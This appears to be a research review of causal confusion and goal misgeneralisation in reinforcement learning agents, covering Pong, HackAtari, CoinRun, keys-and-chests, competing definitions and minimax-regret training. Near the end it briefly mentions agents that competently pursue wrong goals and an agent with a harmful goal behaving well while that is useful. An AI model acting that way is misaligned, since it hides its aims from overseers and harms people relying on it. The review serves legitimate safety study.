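They define the correct model as the one with the smallest error under the worst policy. Relying on f₁ alone gives a worst-case error of 0.1, and relying on f₂ alone gives 1. This criterion selects the safer predictor, which is not necessarily a cause. It also covers only what policies can bring about in one environment. The panel on the cart's track shows the previous position under every policy, so a model that relies on the panel can meet the criterion and still fail when the panel freezes.

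To find revealing policies automatically, Volodin and colleagues trained agents with an extra reward for exposing errors in the current model. In their grid worlds, eating food restores health and keys open chests. On two of the maps, the agent usually has a key when it eats, and the signal for food is noisy, so the model attributes the improvement in health to the key. To expose the mistake, the agent has to use up the key on a chest and then eat.

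In 10 runs per setting, agents that acted at random or pursued the ordinary reward rarely found the correct causal graph on these maps, and never did on the larger one. Agents with the extra reward found it more often. Rewarding the agent for the model's prediction error worked better than rewarding it for testing a particular variable or causal link, because the latter required first picking the right one to test. The researchers designed the features by hand and measured whether the graph was correct, not how well the agent performed.

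de Haan and colleagues used trials to choose among features directly. They trained one policy to work with any subset of its input variables, then ran it with different subsets and favoured the variables that went with high returns. In their version of Hopper, which has 14 input variables and thus 16,384 subsets, it took only tens of episodes to get close to the performance of an imitator that had never seen the previous action. A standard method that also practises in the environment, GAIL, needed about 1,500 episodes. The approach relies on the misleading variable doing harm during the trials. The previous action does, because the imitator's actions replace the expert's, but a lagged copy that still works would not lower the return and might well survive the selection.

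Two other methods control either the starting conditions or how the agent explores. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, set the initial state to find out which observed variables an imitator should ignore, and tested this on CartPole and a simulated robot arm. Lyle and colleagues developed an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses during online learning. It avoided causal confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks.

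An agent with only a fixed dataset can still choose how often to train on each observation. In the earlier example, the two features disagree in 50 of the 1,000 observations. Sampling each of those 50 observations 19 times as often as each of the others makes them half of the training data. The correlation between the two features then drops to 0, and gradient descent learns the difference between their weights as fast as the sum.

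The agent does not know in advance which observations these are. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore favoured observations with a large prediction error or those on which several value networks disagreed. They tested this on a grid world with traffic lights, a maze whose goal was usually in the same place, and a car-racing game. Uniform sampling also reduced the confusion as training went on, but active sampling needed significantly fewer steps. Noise could be a problem for the error-based version, because random outcomes cause large errors that training cannot remove. Gupta and colleagues left tests with noisy rewards and transitions to future work.

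## What do trained agents do when the correlation breaks?

A trained agent can lose reward in a shifted environment for two reasons. It may rely on the spurious variable and respond sensibly to information that is now false, or the new inputs may be so unlike its training data that its network produces an arbitrary output. If the panel on the cart's track freezes at 2, a controller that steers by the panel will act everywhere as it used to act around position 3, whereas a controller that was never trained on a reading of 2 with the cart at position 8 might do anything there.

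An experimenter cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone. They also need a comparison agent that lacks the variable, or evidence that the agent's behaviour follows the variable wherever they move it.

### Setting the lagged copy by hand

The most direct test of a lagged copy is the three-variable experiment with a linear predictor, which Zhang and colleagues and Lyle both report. The variables change according to

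x₁' = x₁ + ε₁

x₂' = x₂ + ε₂

x₃' = x₂ + ε₃

where each ε is random noise. The reward is a linear function of x₁ and x₂, so x₃ is a noisy lagged copy of x₂. The data came from three training environments with different noise distributions. The researchers fitted one linear predictor to x₁ and x₂ and another to all three variables, then tested both in new environments where they fixed x₃ at various values.

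Only the predictor with access to x₃ was affected. Its error has no upper limit, because the experimenter can set x₃ to any value and the predictor multiplies that value by a non-zero weight. This is clear evidence that the predictor relied on x₃. The two predictors learned from the same data and differed only in access to x₃, and unfamiliar values of x₃ can affect a linear model only through its weight on x₃.

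The test measures the Bellman error, which is the difference between the estimate for a state and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This measure can understate the error in the value estimates. Suppose the weight on x₃ is w, the other weights are correct, and the experimenter fixes x₃ at c. Both estimates are then wrong by wc, but the Bellman error changes by only (1 − γ)wc. With γ = 0.9, w = 0.05 and c = 100, each estimate is wrong by 5, but the Bellman error changes by only 0.5.

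It is not obvious why the predictor gave x₃ any weight at all. If the noise averages zero, the expected future value of x₁ or x₂ is its present value. For a reward of x₁ + x₂, the exact value is therefore

V = (x₁ + x₂) / (1 − γ)

A linear model can express this perfectly with a weight of 0 on x₃, so the nonzero weight it learned is not due to a lack of capacity. The appendix to Lyle's thesis describes the implementation of the image and cart-pole experiments but does not explain this nonzero weight.

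An irrelevant variable may get a small weight by chance when data is limited. It may also get weight because the training environments differ. Suppose that x₂ drifts by an average of −1, 0 or 1 per step, depending on the environment. With γ = 0.9, a drift of m adds 90m to the value. Although m is not an input to the predictor, the predictor can estimate it from x₂ − x₃, which equals ε₂ − ε₃ and is m on average.

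If both noise terms have variance 1 around their means, the three environments are equally common, and the runs are short and start from widely scattered points, least squares estimates m as 0.25(x₂ − x₃). The value estimate becomes

10x₁ + 32.5x₂ − 22.5x₃

The weight on x₃ is now more than twice the correct weight on x₁, even with unlimited data. x₃ is not strictly spurious during training here, because it helps reveal the drift, much as the previous position helps reveal a coasting cart's speed. This effect would disappear if the environments differed only in the variance of the noise. The published descriptions mention only "soft interventions" on the noise, which could mean drift or a change in variance alone.

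An earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues reports the same result with a different rule, x₃' = x₃ + ε₃, which makes x₃ a random walk that does not copy x₂. This may be why the word "uncorrelated" remains in the caption of the later versions, where it does not fit a lagged copy. Independent random walks often appear correlated over a limited period because they change slowly, so the weight in the earlier version is more plausibly due to chance.

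The experiment shows that a value estimate can become arbitrarily bad, but because it involves no choice of action, it does not show that an agent would act badly as a result.

### A cart and pole with a scaled copy

Zhang and colleagues did test the agents' actions in their cart-pole experiment, where the cart had to swing the pole up and balance it. The agents saw a copy of one state component with no time lag, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. They also received a number identifying the environment.

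The comparison covered three methods, with 10 random seeds. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), trained on the pooled data. The second method added invariant risk minimisation to SAC's critic, to find features that support the same best predictor in every training environment. The third, the researchers' own MISA, is designed to keep only the information that the environments share. MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test reward than the other two.

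The researchers added noise to the true component to make the copy more attractive, but plain SAC also failed the test without it. A calculation suggests why the noise may matter less than it seems.

Suppose a linear model has to estimate the true component s, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from its noisy reading and the scaled copy. If the noise in the reading has variance 0.01, the best weights are 0.909 on the reading and 0.055 on the copy, and tripling the scale does little harm. Without that noise, the best weights are 1 and 0, but gradient descent takes a long time to reach them. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.95 and the copy varies more, so gradient descent learns one combination of the two weights about 47 times as fast as the other. When it has learned the fast combination but almost none of the slow one, the weights are 0.28 on the reading and 0.45 on the copy.

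| Linear model | Estimate at scale 1 | Estimate at scale 2 | Estimate at scale 3 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading, fully trained | 0.96s | 1.02s | 1.07s |
| No noise, fast combination only | 0.72s | 1.17s | 1.62s |

The partly trained model already explains about 95% of the variance in the training environments, but it overestimates s by 62% in the test. This is the same effect as in the turbine example. SAC's networks are nonlinear and learn from changing targets, so the calculation shows only that the failure can happen without noise.

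The design also leaves some doubt about whether SAC failed because of the copy, the environment's number or both. A network that receives the number can use it to divide the copy by its scale and recover the true component exactly. But the test environment presumably had a number that the agents had never seen, and the scaled copy could exceed its range in training. MISA's better result does not show which input caused SAC's failure, because a method that removes differences between environments discourages the use of both. A test with the copy at scale 3 and a familiar environment number would help to separate the two causes.

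Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments that tested models on unfamiliar images of a simulated running robot, the "cheetah", rather than on broken correlations. In one, a model trained on two background colours had to predict the robot's movements against new colours. In the other, a network learned to imitate an expert from two camera angles and then had to predict the expert's actions from a third. The network's error on the third view increased as training continued, while MISA's increased much more slowly.

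A fixed camera angle does not predict whether the robot is about to earn a high or a low reward, so the growing error suggests that the networks specialised in the familiar views rather than learning to use the angle as a signal of reward. The cart-pole test may involve both problems.

### Steering by the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle roughly matches the ball's height a moment earlier. This correlation is part of the original game rather than something added for an experiment.

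Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents use the correlation. They built agents called SCoBots, which receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. A SCoBot calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree that a person can read.

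For Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%. Gradient descent is very slow to separate features this closely correlated, so an agent has little chance of learning to follow the ball rather than the paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may also be a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on screen. If the ball is sometimes missing from the agent's view, the agent cannot see the full state, and even a perfect value estimate could use the paddle. Agents that combine several successive frames need the paddle less.

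To test whether agents depended on the opponent's paddle, the researchers made the opponent invisible to agents trained on ordinary Pong while it kept playing. The scores of both SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, which learned from images with PPO, fell to about the level of random play. DQN agents had similar drops. In a second test, the opponent was visible but stopped moving after returning the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents' performance drops in both situations.

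The evidence of reliance is strongest for SCoBots, because the decision tree shows which quantity they use. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The first agents therefore failed at a task that can be done well without seeing the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues hid only the opponent, while Li and colleagues masked one side of the Pong screen, which also hides the ball whenever it is there. This may explain why Li and colleagues' finding, that DQN failed even when it learned by playing, differs from this result.

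For deep agents, the evidence is less direct. Dillies and colleagues show a case in which a PPO agent playing Pong chooses the right action while the opponent is visible, but moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. Reliance on the opponent's paddle could explain this, but the network could also fail just because an image with one paddle missing is unfamiliar. The test with the stopped opponent reduces this doubt because all the objects remain on the screen, although in unusual combinations. A more decisive test would vary the height of the opponent's paddle while keeping the ball on the same path. An agent that relies on the paddle should change its own position to match.

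Unlike the panel on the cart's track, which never influences the reward, the opponent's paddle in Pong is a causal ancestor of the reward because it can return the agent's shots. A good player could use the paddle's position to aim. The mistake is to use it as a substitute for the ball. Hiding the opponent leaves the game's rules unchanged but removes some useful information. Stopping the opponent's paddle makes the game easier but changes the dynamics, so that version is not strictly a shifted environment.

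COMET, a method designed to find causes, produced a similar error in the same game. Dillies and colleagues built it to find equations that describe how a game's internal memory changes, and gave it about 8,000 steps of human play. COMET correctly identified the memory cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but also used the ball's vertical speed to explain the opponent's movement. In fact, the opponent moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The equation using speed was simpler and matched most of the data, so the algorithm selected it. Changing the ball's speed and watching the opponent would reveal the error.

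COMET made another error in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. Its equations for the cars' movement included a memory cell that stayed at −1 until the game ended. When the researchers changed this cell, the cars' speed stayed the same. Data in which a variable never changes cannot show that it is irrelevant, as with the panel that always shows 5 during training.

### What importance maps failed to reveal

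An importance map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Such maps did not reveal the problem in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues found that maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. A good player would watch these three objects, so the agents appeared to be using the right information.

A map of this kind shows where the network is sensitive, but not what it does with the information. Consider two simple controllers. One moves towards the ball and looks at the opponent only to decide where to aim. The other estimates the ball's height as

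0.1 × ball's height + 0.9 × opponent's height

and moves there. Both respond to all three objects, since each also needs to know where its own paddle is. But if the opponent stops 50 pixels away from the ball's height, the second controller's estimate is wrong by 45 pixels, while the first still reaches the ball.

Saliency maps were more useful in *Sonic the Hedgehog* than in Pong. A Sonic player doesn't need to watch the timer and score display, so a highlight there was suspicious in itself, whereas the misleading object in Pong also has a legitimate use.

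The decision tree was more informative because it explicitly showed the relation between the objects. It does not necessarily explain a deep agent trained on images, because the two kinds of agent learned from different inputs, and a similar drop in score does not prove that they used the same rule. But the tree gave the researchers a hypothesis about the deep agents that they could test by changing the game.

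### Easier versions of Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to other games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Since the games' source code is not available, they change values in the emulated console's memory while a game is running. To stop the opponent in Pong, for example, they replace its new vertical position with the previous one whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

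Some researchers argue that simplified games are a better test of shortcuts than harder ones. An agent that fails in a harder game may lack a skill it never needed before, but one that fails in an easier game probably did not learn the original in the intended way. In one simplified version of Freeway, the cars stand still. In Frostbite, where the player jumps across floating ice, the blocks are aligned and static. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her child, the usual monkeys and falling coconuts are removed.

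The researchers tested agents on 17 games and about 30 variations of them. The agents included DQN, PPO, several other deep learning methods and agents that receive objects instead of images. All had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Every type of agent performed worse on average in the variations. SCoBots had the smallest average drop, about 20%. IMPALA, which trains a larger network on data from many parallel games, still scored above the human expert level on average in the modified games.

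A separate study compared agents with about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then was tested for 15 minutes on that game, followed by 15 minutes on the variation. Human scores rose strongly in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chased the player, and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did even worse.

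People always played the variation last, so practice may account for part of the increase in their scores, although the researchers also noticed signs of fatigue among those playing Ms. Pac-Man. Human practice cannot explain why the agents' scores fell so sharply.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results are strong evidence that the agents' skills are narrow, but in most games they do not identify a misleading feature. The changes are of several kinds:

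| Game | Change | Can the changed feature affect reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | Yes, it can return the agent's shots |
| Freeway | Cars stop | Yes, collisions delay the crossing |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | Yes, punching monkeys earns points |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks become static | Yes, the player has to land on them |
| Several games | Objects change colour | Not if only the appearance changes |

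A shifted environment must keep the dynamics and rewards the same, and only changes of appearance do that. But a colour that never changed during training did not predict high or low return, so a network that fails when the colour changes has probably become too specialised in familiar images. Agents that work from lists of objects were hardly affected by changes of appearance, but their performance still dropped sharply in most games where the rules or movements changed.

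In Kangaroo, agents can fail for another reason. Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys in the original game earns more points than climbing up to rescue the child. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight, even though the game's story suggests rescuing the child. An agent that has learned this will do badly when the monkeys disappear because it can no longer do something that really did produce reward, not because it mistook a correlation for a cause.

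In Freeway, an agent that has only met moving traffic may never have learned what to do between stationary cars. People find this variation easy, but they can draw on experience of real roads, which an agent trained on one game does not have. The Pong result is more specific because the researchers identified the feature, measured its correlation with the ball and trained agents that could not use it.

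Results from one variation also cannot rule out other shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues warn that if the collection becomes popular, agents may overfit to its particular changes. An agent trained to ignore the opponent's paddle might still use another feature that follows the ball.

### Whether the value estimate or the policy is misled

The three-variable test showed errors in value estimates, while the Pong tests showed errors in actions. Errors in value estimates do not necessarily lead to errors in actions. On the cart's track, the optimal values at position 3 are 0.447 for moving right and 0.363 for moving left. Suppose a frozen panel adds 0.3 to both estimates. They become 0.747 and 0.663, so a controller that picks the higher value still moves right. The panel changes the decision only if it adds over 0.084 more to the estimate for moving left than to the estimate for moving right.

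After an actor-critic agent has been trained, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so the critic's mistakes cannot affect those actions directly. But the critic may have harmed the actor during training, either by giving it misleading scores or, if the two share part of a network, by training the shared part to represent features that are useful only for predicting values.

Whether the actor or the critic has more reason to use a spurious variable depends on the task. On the track, the best action is to move right everywhere, so the panel is of no use to a well-trained actor, but it helps a critic predict how soon the reward will arrive. In Pong, the agent can use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. The paddle alone is much less useful for predicting who will win the next point, so the actor has a stronger reason than the critic to depend on it. DQN has no separate actor,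 but it can make the same mistake if it values "up" above "down" whenever the opponent's paddle is higher.

The timer in *Sonic* can mislead both models because it indicates how much reward remains and which obstacle comes next. Song and colleagues' agents could play the training level from the timer display alone, but this result does not show which model learned to use it first.

Lyle provides indirect evidence that values require more detailed features than actions do. In Atari games, Lyle trained new networks to reproduce different outputs of a trained agent. Some learned its action values, and others learned only its advantages, defined here as each action's value minus the average over all actions. Lyle then measured how much an update for one state changed the predictions for other states. These changes were much larger in the networks that learned advantages than in the rest, yet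 the advantage networks still performed well. Subtracting the average removes anything that shifts all the actions' values equally, including the kind of error that the frozen panel added in the example above.

This fits Lyle's finding that, early in training, critics with their own networks behave more like lookup tables than actors do. Lyle measured this in Procgen, a set of games with many generated levels, using an implementation by Raileanu and Fergus (2021) that separates the two models. A critic that memorises levels can learn which ones usually end in a high return without learning what causes it, and an actor with a separate network does not need to learn those details.

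But separating the models or removing the critic does not guarantee good actions in new levels. In another experiment, Lyle trained new networks to imitate the actions of PPO agents trained on Procgen, using only the training levels. The new networks did not have to predict values. The gap between training and test performance shrank slightly in most games, though not in Maze. Where the original gap was moderate, the new network's test score was usually close to the old agent's, and slightly better in four games. In the two games with almost no gap, imitation improved performance on both training and test levels.

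If errors in value targets had been the main obstacle, imitation should have helped more. The results suggest that the training levels often varied too little for the network to find a rule that worked elsewhere, or that the network failed to find it. They cannot show how much a spurious variable contributed, because the test levels differed in many ways at once.

An experimenter could test whether a lagged copy of the state misleads the actor or the critic first by saving both models at regular intervals during training. For each saved pair, the experimenter would change the copy while keeping the true state fixed, then measure how much the critic's estimate and the actor's action probabilities change. Tests that measure only the final score cannot establish which model was misled first.

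## When does a misleading feature become a wrong goal?

When a correlation breaks, an agent may misjudge values but act as before, act incompetently, or competently pursue something other than the reward. Only the last of these is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues consider it more dangerous than incompetence because the agent can use its skills to reach harmful states that random behaviour would hardly ever reach, while an incompetent agent does harm only by accident.

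### From wrong values to wrong actions

An error in the value estimates changes the agent's choice only if it favours a worse action over the best one by more than the difference between their true values. An error that raises the estimates for all actions equally, as with the frozen panel on the cart's track, does not change what the agent does.

A landmark can cause such an error. Suppose a green sign stood beside the loading bay throughout training, and the controller learned to judge each position by its distance from the sign. Someone now moves the sign to position 2 while the cart is at position 5. Position 4 is two steps from the sign, so the controller values it at 0.86, the correct value for position 8. The true value of position 4 is 0.51. Position 6 is four steps from the sign, so the controller values it at 0.66, which happens to be correct. Because the controller overvalues position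 4 by 0.35, the cart turns round and drives to the sign, still handling slipping wheels as well as it did before.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the environment and the reward. A more accurate model of the environment makes incompetent behaviour less likely, but it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

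### CoinRun and keys-and-chests

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

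The coin did have some influence. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that.

CoinRun agents can also fail through incompetence. Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the image's contrast, which leaves the levels unchanged but stops the agent's skills from working.

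When the coin was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably in the test, and a larger share helped further. Varying the goal's position was less effective in a maze where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right-hand corner later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese in varying positions within a small region around the corner still used location as a guide, and this stopped only when the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent heading for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away.

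In keys-and-chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agents still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent finds keys more often than it earns rewards.

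The agent needs keys to open chests, so a key is not a spurious variable. The agent's mistake was to value keys regardless of how many chests were left. A wrong goal can therefore develop from a real cause of reward as well as from a feature that only correlates with it.

### The actor and critic learned different things

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the ends of levels than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

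The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had followed the critic, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The actor never needed to learn to stop during training, because touching the coin ended the level. The experiment shows that we cannot identify an agent's wrong goal from its value estimates alone. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could go wrong in this way even if the critic had learned the true value function.

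### Definitions and the dispute over "goal"

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. One treats it as an "agent" that pursues some reward function R, and the other as a "device" that follows a fixed rule d. For a trajectory τ, the two explanations give the probabilities

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

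where η(R) and η(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward function and each rule. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev there.

One test of the definition used scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where a lower value means a better fit. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation. The definition therefore classified the efficient paths as goal misgeneralisation and the wandering paths as incompetence. In larger environments, the sums are too hard to compute, and it is unclear which prior probabilities to use.

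*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the behaviour amounts to performing some task well. A model is capable of a task if it could quickly be tuned to perform that task. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent only with a different goal.

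In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent competently followed this bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its rewards. It did worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which showed incompetence rather than a wrong goal.

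*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition that requires the agent to be optimal for its wrong goal.

| Definition | Evidence of competence | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | A goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule | Low reward |
| Shah and colleagues | The agent performs another task well and is capable of the intended one | It does not perform the intended task well |
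| Friedl and colleagues | The agent is optimal for another goal in the new environments | It is far from optimal for the intended goal |

None of these definitions specifies how bad the outcome has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward, and proposes comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. By this standard, a CoinRun agent that misses the coin does no harm because it earns 0, but the agent that follows the wrong bot leaves things worse than if it had not been deployed.

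The meaning of "goal" is in dispute. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer models the agent and its possible goals. If a mouse in a maze heads for a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding it, so even random wandering counts as optimal. They also object to searching for goals inside a model, because this assumes that researchers can list the possible goals and tell them apart.

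CoinRun illustrates the objection, because "collect the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all describe the same behaviour in training. The permeable wall ruled out "stay at the wall" as a description of the actor, but a finite number of tests cannot rule out every alternative. Langosco and colleagues claim only that a plausible wrong goal exists, and Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want to pursue it.

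The objection is sound if "goal" means a single fact about what an agent wants. It matters less if a goal is a short description that predicts what the agent will do in new situations, because experiments can test those predictions. But behaviour alone can mislead in other ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and that an agent with a harmful goal may behave well when doing so is useful. The study therefore also tests whether information about the goal can be decoded from a language model's internal activations.

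### Why rare exceptions may not correct the goal

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies there. They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof shows only that this is possible, since which goal an agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm.

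Even when training contains exceptions, they may be too rare to change what the agent learns. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agents from monsters but gave no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so a preference for shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

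*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how often a misleading feature and the intended goal must diverge in training for the wrong goal to be ruled out. Suppose the sign stands beside the bay in 990 of 1,000 track layouts and elsewhere in the other 10. A controller that always drives to the sign scores 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so its average is 0.99. A controller that always drives to the bay scores 1 in every layout. Training usually stops a little short of the optimum. If any policy within 0.01 of the best average is good enough, training may produce the one that drives to the sign.

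The paper's first theorem generalises this. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than a fixed amount C of return, and suppose that pursuing the proxy is optimal for the true goal in all the others. A policy that pursues the proxy can lose at most 1 in each situation in the first group, so its average return in training is at most α below the best possible. If ε is the largest shortfall allowed in training, this policy is acceptable whenever α ≤ ε. If pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in a share β of situations after deployment, the policy can lose more than βC on average.

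The alternative is to minimise the worst-case expected regret. Regret is the difference between the return that the best policy would earn in a situation and the return that the agent earns:

G(π; θ) = max V(π'; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the situation, such as one track layout, and the maximum is over all policies π'. An adversary chooses the situations with the highest regret. It would test the sign-following controller only on the 10 exceptional layouts, where the controller's regret is 1, so the number of ordinary layouts would make no difference.

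By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible has an average regret of at most ε under any distribution over the available situations. If the policy can observe which situation it is in, it could act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every situation, so its average regret cannot exceed ε either.

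Maximising the worst-case return would not give the same protection. If one layout has a blocked track, every controller scores 0 there, so an adversary that looks for low returns can choose this layout every time, and the agent learns nothing about signs. Regret is 0 on the blocked track because no policy could do better.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find or create situations that separate the two goals, and the reward is correct in those situations. These are strong assumptions, but the designer does not need to know in advance what the proxy is.

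Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys-and-chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in exceptional ones. They varied the share of exceptional levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

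The researchers compared standard training on randomly drawn levels with two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. One method stores these levels and repeats them, and the other also makes small changes to them. The methods estimated regret using either the best return seen so far on a level or the true maximum return, which the researchers computed with a separate algorithm.

Standard training led to the wrong goal in the corner maze and keys-and-chests unless about 10% of the levels were exceptional. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The method that changes levels, when it used the true maximum returns, was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. When there were no exceptional levels, it succeeded only if its changes could create them.

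The results were worse when the method had to estimate regret from experience, and in keys-and-chests the method that changes levels did worse than standard training. High returns in the exceptional levels are hard to achieve by chance, so the best return seen so far was below the true maximum and the regret estimate was too low. The experiments support the theory when regret estimates are accurate, but a practical method does not yet have access to the true maximum.

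The 2% from CoinRun is also not a general rule. It was the smallest nonzero share that Langosco and colleagues tested, and the grid worlds required between about 1% and 10% under standard training.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

When several goals fit the training tasks, the order of those tasks can influence which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 PPO agents to find objects in mazes. Each object, such as a red cross, had a colour and a shape. Some agents learned to find one object, while others learned to find one object and then learned to find another. For 190 of the agents, training also included a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

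Each test maze contained two objects. The 4 colours and 6 shapes made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. One of the colours and two of the shapes had never been goals. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing object A over object B was

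1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

For the 108 agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because these agents had only seen one object at a time. The result supports describing these agents as having goals in the predictive sense, because 24 scores summarise most of an agent's 276 choices. However, the scores are fitted to the same agent's behaviour, so they do not yet show that its choices can be predicted from its training history.

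Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. In an earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues, colour had more influence. Agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both studies used convolutional networks trained with PPO, so this combination alone does not determine the preference. The particular images probably matter too.

Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature, which resembles gradient starvation.

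Brown and Young built a model to predict preferences from the training history. It has ten hidden variables, equal to the total number of colours and shapes in the test mazes. In the model's simplest form, an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training on a goal raises that goal's value until it reaches 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant. Each feature's share of the increase is proportional to the square of its salience, a number that describes how readily the network learns that feature.

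Suppose all features are equally salient and the fixed level is 4. The weights then develop as follows:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

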